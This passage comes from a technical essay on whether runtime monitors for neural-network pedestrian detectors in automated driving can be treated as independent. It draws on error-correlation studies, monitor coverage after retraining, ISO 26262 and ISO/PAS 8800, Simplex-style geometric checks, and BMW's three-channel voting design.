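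This is a plausible reason to expect fewer joint failures, but the paper does not measure c. Suppose all three subsystems miss only in the same 1 percent of hours, perhaps during heavy snow. An average rate of 1 in 100,000 then means a rate of 1 in 1,000 in those hours. Even if the misses are independent within those hours, any two subsystems miss together with probability 0.01 × 0.001² = 10⁻⁸, which makes c equal to 100. The bound on the error rate is then 60 times the target.

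Littlewood and colleagues argue that using sensors based on different physical principles reduces shared sensor failures but does not ensure that design faults in the processing software are independent. A camera network and a laser-scan network can both fail on crouching people if their training data contain hardly any.

### How strongly networks' errors correlate

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how often separately trained networks make errors on the same inputs. They use the correlation ρ between the errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. If each network has a small error rate p, then

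P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

Dividing by p gives the share of the first network's errors on which the second network also fails, which is about ρ + p. When p is very small, this share of uncaught errors is roughly ρ.

If each network fails on one input in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both fail on one input in a million. A correlation of only 0.01 raises that to 11 in a million, and a correlation of 0.6 raises it to about 600. At the much lower failure rate in the Mobileye argument, a correlation of 0.01 corresponds to a c of about 1,000.

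The researchers trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or CIFAR-10 photographs. They varied whether the two networks had the same training images, the same architecture and the same method of setting the initial weights. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the correlations and average error rates, treating both networks in a pair as equally accurate:

| Task and pair of networks | Error correlation | First network's errors that the second also makes | The same share under independence |
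|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, all three the same | 0.71 | 74% | 9% |
| Letters, all three different | 0.58 | 62% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, all three the same | 0.73 | 80% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, all three different | 0.65 | 77% | 34% |

Nearly all of the reduction in correlation came from using different training images. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. The networks trained on different images were also less accurate, so their lower correlation helped less than it might seem.

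The results show that separate training data and a different architecture do not guarantee independence. However, these networks had only two or three convolutional layers, and the images were at most 32 pixels wide, so the correlation could be different for large detectors on the road.

The correlation counts every case in which both networks are wrong, even if their answers differ. A monitor that raises an alarm when two classifiers disagree would catch some of these cases. It would not catch a pedestrian that two detectors both miss, because both would report an empty road.

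### Errors that both networks make with confidence

Gottschalk and colleagues also divided the images into eight equal groups according to how confident the two networks were. In pairs that differed in all three respects, the correlation was 0.27 for letters and 0.23 for CIFAR-10 in the least confident group, and 1.0 and 0.99 in the most confident group. When both networks were very confident and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too.

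This limits how much a second network adds to a confidence threshold. The threshold already catches many of the uncertain errors, so the remaining silent failures are mostly confident errors, which a second network is least likely to catch.

The near-perfect correlation may partly reflect problems with the test data. If a label is wrong, two networks that correctly recognise the image both count as mistaken. Some handwritten letters are ambiguous even to people. The most confident groups presumably contain few errors, so even a few such images could have a large effect.

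### Training networks to differ

Engineers can try to reduce the correlation during training. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty that discourages each network from giving a high probability to the other's wrong answers. A moderate penalty reduced the correlation on letters from about 0.7 to about 0.5. The accuracy of the networks' combined answer rose almost one percentage point, from about 93.5 percent.

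A very strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91 percent to about 72 percent. A lower correlation does not help if it comes from many more errors. Two networks that each fail on 28 percent of letters fail together on 7.8 percent even if their errors are independent, whereas two that each fail on 9 percent, with a correlation of 0.7, fail together on only 6.5 percent.

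Adding more networks helped less than it would have if they had failed independently. In a group of five separately trained networks, none recognised the letter correctly in about 4 percent of cases. With independent errors, all five would have failed on only about six letters in a million.

Giving the networks different inputs worked better. The researchers showed five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, as a simple stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation was only 0.24. All five networks still failed together on about 3 percent of digits, compared with about 0.1 percent if their failures were independent.

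The low correlation may partly reflect the networks' high error rates of 18 to 30 percent, since many errors could have been specific to one viewing angle. The result still supports using different sensors rather than several networks that receive the same image, but a test is needed with real cameras, radar and laser scanners, whose views differ much more than those of a rotated digit.

### The cost of proving independence

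Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly testing whether a car's perception is much safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. With the same optimistic assumptions, two independent subsystems would reduce the number of frames to about 52 million. If the subsystems' errors had a correlation of 0.01, the test would need about 37 billion frames.

To get most of the benefit of independence, a team has to show that the correlation between the network's and checker's failures is no larger than the error rate p. When the true correlation is zero, an estimate of it from N frames has a standard error of about 1/√N, so the team needs a few times 1/p² frames.

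If p is 0.001, this comes to about three or four million frames. Directly showing with 95 percent confidence that the pair fails together less than once in a million frames takes about three million frames without a joint failure. Proving that the correlation is low enough therefore saves no testing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for conventional life-critical software at the very low failure rates it requires.

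Redundancy may still be useful when failures are correlated. Based on the lowest correlations in their experiments, Gottschalk and colleagues expect it to reduce the necessary test data by at most a factor of ten. This is much smaller than the factor of nearly 30,000 that they calculate for two independent subsystems in the optimistic case.

### Why coverage changes when the monitor does not

Even a careful measurement can become outdated when engineers retrain the network. This happened in the driving simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, even though the monitor shared no sensor, features or training data with the network.

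These are the results in the default traffic setting:

| Version of the network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

A better network does not always make the monitor less effective. Between the first and second versions of the network, the crash rate without the monitor nearly halved while coverage stayed the same. Between the second and fifth versions, however, the average crash rate over the four traffic settings fell from 0.60 to 0.42 per kilometre without the monitor but rose from 0.154 to 0.174 with it.

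The monitor's design determines how well it handles each kind of hazard, but how often each kind occurs depends on the network's behaviour. The mix of hazards can therefore change with the network, even when the monitor is built separately.

Suppose a monitor prevents 90 percent of collisions with a vehicle ahead but only 20 percent of collisions with something coming from the side. If 80 of the network's 100 crashes are with a vehicle ahead and 20 are from the side, the monitor prevents 76 of them, so its coverage is 76 percent. Suppose further training then removes 60 of the crashes with a vehicle ahead and none of the others. The monitor now prevents 22 of the remaining 40 crashes, and its coverage drops to 55 percent.

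In this example, the car with the monitor still becomes safer, with 18 crashes instead of 24. Removing preventable crashes can lower coverage, but it doesn't make a car with a monitor crash more often. That happens only if some hazards that the monitor handles badly become more common, or if the network makes existing hazards harder to handle, perhaps by driving faster. For example, if side collisions rose from 20 to 30 while the other kind fell to 20, there would be 50 crashes without the monitor but 26 with it, up from 24.

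Terrosi and colleagues do not report crashes by kind, so it is unclear which changes caused the increase. The small difference between 0.120 and 0.125 in the default setting could also be chance. The simulation allowed emergency braking only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. The monitor could therefore prevent crashes but not cause them, so the simulation left out one way a monitor can make a car less safe.

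Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether using a monitor's alarms to train the network would reduce coverage further. Coverage could easily fall this way for a pedestrian detector if engineers label the frames that the monitor flags and retrain the detector on them. Suppose the detector makes 100 errors, and the monitor flags 60 and misses 40. If retraining fixes half of the flagged errors and none of the others, 70 errors remain, of which the monitor flags 30. Coverage has fallen from 60 to 43 percent, although neither the monitor nor the number of silent failures has changed. A team that still used the old coverage figure would expect 28 silent failures among the 70 errors instead of the actual 40.

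## What would it take to justify treating a checker as independent?

A team can seldom show that a checker is independent of the primary network in every respect, but it can justify narrower claims. It might claim that a software bug in the camera cannot disable both the network and the checker, or that the checker catches at least 90 percent of the network's misses at night. The system's design can support the first claim, but the second needs test results, and new ones whenever the network changes.

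### What a network and its checker can have in common

A checker may be a monitor that raises an alarm or a second channel that detects obstacles itself. Either can share much more with the primary network than a backbone:

| Shared element | What separation looks like | Main cost | Joint failures that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A sensor that uses a different physical principle | Hardware, calibration and matching two views of the scene | Neither sensor has a view of the person, who is behind a van |
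| Preprocessing | Separate software from the raw data onwards | Extra computation and maintenance | The raw data contain too little information |
| Pretrained weights | A different starting model, or none | More training, and possibly lower accuracy | Both models have the same gaps in their pretraining |
| Training images | Separate collections from different drives | A second collection, or fewer images for each network | Both collections lack the same rare situation |
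| Labels | Different annotators and labelling rules | A second labelling effort | Both groups mislabel the same ambiguous objects |
| Definition of the task | A check for any obstacle, not only pedestrians | More needless braking | The danger is not yet an obstacle, such as a child about to run out |
| Processor | A separate chip, memory and power supply | Hardware and energy | Both programs run correctly and give the wrong answer |
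| Update schedule | Separate releases, with a test of the pair after each | Slower releases | The streets change and neither version reflects it |

Separating the monitor from the detector at a later stage does not help much if they still share an earlier one. If the same software shrinks every camera image from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide before either receives it, a distant pedestrian shrinks from 9 pixels wide to 3, and a second backbone cannot restore the lost detail. Giving the monitor a full-resolution crop of the road ahead would remove this common cause of failure and cost much less than a new sensor.

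Shared labels are a particular problem because they can also hide a joint failure from the test. If the labelling rules tell annotators to skip people who are more than 80 percent hidden, both networks learn to ignore them. The test images are labelled under the same rules, so missing these people does not count as an error, and the measured coverage stays high.

Separate processors are probably the easiest kind of separation to demonstrate, but they don't help when the network misses a pedestrian, because a copy of the same network on a second chip will miss the same pedestrian. Training the two networks on different images helps more, although the small image classifiers that Gottschalk and colleagues trained this way still shared most of their errors.

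Redefining the task can help even when the checker is simple. In Yang and Wang's driving simulations, the detector labelled a pedestrian as a statue and the rule-based monitor accepted the label. A check for obstacles of any kind would not need to distinguish between the two.

### What the safety standards require

ISO 26262, a safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades safety requirements from ASIL A, the least strict, to ASIL D. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, part of a manual for safety-analysis software, defines failures as dependent if the probability that they occur together is not the product of their separate probabilities. Two elements are independent if no dependent failure between them could violate a safety requirement. When engineers assign a requirement redundantly to "sufficiently independent elements", they may give each element a lower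 grade.

To justify treating a checker as independent, engineers carry out a dependent failure analysis. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, the aim is to identify single causes that could defeat the required independence. A power cut that stops two computers is a common cause failure. If one computer crashes and floods the other with faulty messages, the failure is cascading.

Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a public checklist for this analysis, includes shared libraries, memory, operating systems, input data and development staff. It has no entry for learned features, pretrained weights or training images, though users are invited to add other causes. An engineer could enter a shared backbone as a reused software module, or as one function that sends data to two others. But the checklist's questions about such data cover only loss, delay and corruption, and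 a backbone's features can arrive on time and uncorrupted yet omit a pedestrian.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) covers the analysis of dependent failures but excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing is broken. It therefore sets no limit on how much the learned features of a network and its checker may overlap. ISO marked this part for revision in July 2024, and the next edition is a working draft.

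A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with perception errors that occur without any fault. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), adapts both standards to machine learning. It applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, which includes a learned monitor. Its introduction states that detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk are not possible, because applications vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. Each project therefore has to build its own safety argument.

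ISO/PAS 8800 includes clauses on retraining and renewed approval. Its August 2024 draft also has headings for architectural redundancy, unfamiliar data and transfer learning, but none for measuring the overlap between two networks' features. ISO says the document does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. The specification has been due for revision since February 2026.

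Aviation regulators have worked on similar questions. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes EASA's 2020 roadmap, its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, and a 2022 report by the FAA, the American regulator, on camera-based landing. EASA distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the internal representation, but this distinction does not settle whether a monitor would fail on the same runway as the network.

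Valentin proposes testing learned features by leaving part of the data out of training and then checking that the held-out data's features have not collapsed onto those of other inputs. A certifier could use this test to look for one known weakness in a backbone, but passing it would not show how often a monitor misses the network's errors.

### An obstacle check that does not learn

Another way to avoid shared features is to use a checker with no features to share. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The simple controller takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state.

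*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Perception Simplex, a version of Simplex for perception. The safety layer in Perception Simplex uses a conventional geometric algorithm to group laser points into obstacles. It stops the car if it finds a dangerous obstacle that the learned network has missed, but it does not classify the obstacle.

Engineers can derive which obstacles the algorithm is guaranteed to detect. An obstacle of height y at distance x is within the guarantee if

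y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The guarantee then covers a child one metre tall at up to 80 metres, but a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, only at up to 10 metres.

This bound also limits the car's speed. If the car reacts after half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop within 10 metres from about 32 km/h. That is the highest speed at which it could be guaranteed to stop for a person lying on the road. A guarantee that covered only the standing child would allow about 108 km/h.

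The check shares no training images, labels or learned features with the primary network. It may still share the laser scanner, and the proof assumes that all sensors work properly. The proof also assumes static obstacles, although Bansal and colleagues note that it remains valid for obstacles moving away from the car. The guarantee therefore covers a pedestrian standing in the lane but not one who steps out from the kerb, even if the algorithm would often detect that person too.

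### When the check uses the learned network's output

Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a car parked safely in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex reduces this problem by letting the safety layer use the learned system's lane detection. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but it releases the throttle without braking for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores those farther away.

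Safety engineers usually avoid sharing features between a monitor and the network it guards. According to Bansal and colleagues, standards including ISO 26262 and aviation's DO-178C prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable information. They derive a condition under which they consider an exception safe.

The derivation represents the driving software as a graph with no loops. Each node is a function, such as lane detection or planning, and each arrow is a path along which a fault can spread with some probability. The safety layer may use a learned function only if no chain of arrows connects that function with the learned obstacle detector in either direction. If the obstacle detector fails but lane detection is correct, the probability of an unsafe action remains zero, as in Perception Simplex.

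If lane detection fails as well, the guarantee no longer applies. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error by itself leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the probability that an unchecked missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both learned functions fail, the probabilities of an unsafe action are:

| Design | Formula | With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9, f₃ = 0.5 |
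|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.92 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.56 |

Bansal and colleagues call the increase in overall risk marginal and point out that the original design gave no guarantee in this case either. They compare correct lane detection to working brakes, which any safety layer has to assume. But a lane error can make the new safety layer ignore an obstacle that the old one would have stopped for. How much risk this adds depends on how often the two learned functions fail together.

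The condition rules out a path from one function to the other but allows a common source that feeds both, so it does not limit joint failures. In the experiments, lane detection and obstacle detection were outputs of the same end-to-end driving model. A backbone that supplies both outputs satisfies the condition because neither output feeds into the other.

Suppose lane detection is wrong in one frame in 1,000 overall. If its errors are independent of the obstacle detector's, an unsafe action follows a missed obstacle with probability 0.001 × 0.56 = 0.00056. If glare degrades the shared features so that lane detection is wrong in 20 percent of the frames with a missed obstacle, the probability is 0.112, 200 times as high. The theorem is true in both cases because it applies only when lane detection is correct.

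A monitor that reads the detector's own backbone relies on a function upstream of the detector's output, and the paper proves that this breaks the original guarantee. If a fault in the backbone makes the detector miss an obstacle and also misleads the check half the time, the probability of an unsafe action rises from 0 to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Such a monitor can still be useful, but the original proof does not apply to it because that proof depends on keeping the two layers separate.

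### Does a simple check brake too often?

Bansal and colleagues tested both designs in a driving simulator. They made the learned system miss an obstacle by replaying actions recorded on an empty road. Each design drove ten times towards an obstacle in its own lane and ten times past one in the next lane:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
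| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The objection that simple checks brake too often therefore holds for Perception Simplex, at least in this scenario. Lane information removed most of the needless stops. Completed routes took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5 because the car slowed while passing the obstacle. All the tests were run in clear daylight without traffic, and lane detection was assumed to be correct, so they do not cover the case where both learned functions fail.

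Instead of braking immediately, the safety layer can also send the obstacle's position back to the planner and let it propose another route. The safety layer then checks that route and brakes if it is unsafe. This does not weaken the check, since every action must still pass it. In a separate simulation with a different planner, the car completed 29 of 39 routes this way.

The objection that simple checks detect too little is harder to answer. A geometric check cannot predict that a child on the pavement will run into the road, and its guarantee covers low obstacles only at short range. Driving more slowly helps with low obstacles but may be impractical on a fast road. The check is most useful for catching one error, a missed obstacle already in the lane, alongside other measures for people who may move into it.

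### How BMW separates its channels

BMW has published a more elaborate design. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind the company's Personal Pilot L3, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper simplifies the architecture and uses illustrative numbers.

In the simplified version, a camera, a radar and a laser scanner each have their own neural network for tracking objects. Each channel also has a simple check that the car is keeping a safe distance. The car brakes if at least two of the three channels request emergency braking. This prevents one channel's false alarm from stopping the car, which partly answers the objection about needless braking. A separate comfort channel handles ordinary driving, and the emergency function acts only when the comfort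 channel does not respond enough.

The three networks learn from separate datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. BMW's engineers also examine the training and evaluation tools, because an error in a shared tool could affect all three. Each channel needs estimates of the lane's position and the car's speed. The example ignores errors in these estimates for simplicity, but a real analysis would have to include them if the channels share the estimates.

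Werling and colleagues illustrate how much testing independence would save. In their example, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people respectively in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. A cautious estimate of their failure probabilities is 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same person is about 0.000011. Reaching that estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops.

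Even a rare common cause can eliminate that saving. If it made two sensors miss the same pedestrian in one encounter in 10,000, the failure probability would be about ten times higher. A test with 1,000 encounters would have a 90 percent chance of containing no such miss.

The paper gives a realistic candidate for such a cause. Radar and laser-scan software can both have difficulty telling stationary objects from the background. If both miss a stopped vehicle, the camera is outvoted and cannot trigger the brakes, even if it detects the vehicle clearly.

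BMW's engineers model the dependence between channels in their final risk estimate instead of assuming independence. They look for conditions that affect each channel and represent the links between them in a Bayesian network, a graph of conditional probabilities. A condition with a weak effect still belongs in the model if it affects several channels. Rain, for example, shortens detection distances and also makes the road slippery, so the car may notice an obstacle late when it needs more distance to stop.

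BMW keeps the original safety grade for all three perception channels, even though they are separate. ISO 26262 allows a lower grade only if each channel can meet the original requirement by itself, and no perception channel can do so with certainty.

### The assumption to write down

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documents, that a system is acceptably safe in its intended conditions. For a monitor that shares a backbone with a pedestrian detector, the case should not contain the assumption that their failures are independent. It could instead contain a statement like this:

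> When detector version 12 misses a pedestrian in the car's path within 50 metres, monitor version 5 raises an alarm within half a second in at least 90 percent of encounters, for each cause of error on the attached list. On ordinary roads it raises at most one false alarm per 100 hours.

The numbers are only examples, but the other parts of the statement matter. It concerns the detector's own errors instead of unfamiliar images, measured over encounters instead of video frames. It includes the versions because retraining the detector can change the coverage, as it did in the driving simulation by Terrosi and colleagues.

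Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains why the list of causes matters. His framework sets a separate target for each class of error. For class k, the share of errors that the runtime measures catch has to satisfy

coverageₖ ≥ required coverageₖ.

Good results for one class of error cannot make up for poor results in another. Burton's example is also a pedestrian detector. For people missed because the network generalises badly, he lists comparison with another sensor as the runtime measure. He lists out-of-distribution detection only for false positives, where the network reports people who are not there. Burton warns that some classes of error, including missed objects, may have no effective runtime measure, so engineers have to prevent more of those errors during training.

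Suppose a team collects 260 encounters in which the detector missed a pedestrian, and sorts them by cause:

| Cause of the miss | Missed by the detector | Caught by the monitor | Measured coverage | Coverage shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 120 | 114 | 95% | 90% |
| Partly hidden person | 100 | 92 | 92% | 86% |
| Crouching or lying person | 40 | 12 | 30% | 18% |

Overall coverage is 84 percent, which hides the failure on crouching and lying people. The test supports the 90 percent claim for darkness. The team needs either more encounters with partly hidden people or a weaker claim about them. It needs a different checker for crouching and lying people. The laser-based obstacle check is an obvious candidate because it doesn't rely on having learned what a crouching person looks like, but the team would still have to measure how many of the 28 silent failures it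 prevents.

### Collecting the evidence and keeping it current

Ordinary driving would take a long time to produce 260 misses, so a team has to create some of them. BMW's engineers do this on test tracks with dummy targets, varying the conditions systematically. Werling and colleagues compare two ways to plan such tests, using simulated data. Changing one of four conditions at a time took 100 runs and failed to identify one condition that mattered. Testing all 16 combinations took 96 runs, found that condition, and showed that its effect depended on the car's speed.

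For pedestrians, the four conditions could be light, posture, distance and how much of the person is hidden. A detector might find a crouching person by day and a standing person at night, but miss someone crouching in the dark. Only a test that combines crouching with darkness would reveal this failure.

The engineers record the raw sensor data from each run. When the software changes, they can feed the recordings through the new version without returning to the track. This makes it practical to measure coverage again after every retraining, once they have refitted the monitor.

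Recordings do not represent a new camera, and they stop being a fair test if engineers use them to tune the monitor. Hodge and colleagues recommend keeping training and verification data separate and having independent testers verify the model before deployment.

The team should also keep collecting evidence after release. Hodge and colleagues say that the system has to log any event that would invalidate the safety case, and that the team has to plan how it will respond to alarms. A laser-based check would help with this too, because whenever it stops the car for an obstacle that the detector missed and the monitor did not flag, the team has found a probable silent failure without labeling hours of video.

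Even if the monitor meets every target, the team cannot claim it will catch misses whose causes are not on the list. For instance, a person in a costume may leave no useful trace in the shared backbone. The team can multiply the detector's overall error rate by the monitor's average miss rate only if the tested encounters represent the detector's errors on the road. The laser-based check may stop the car for the person in the costume, but its guarantee applies only if that person is tall enough for the distance and is standing still or moving away.
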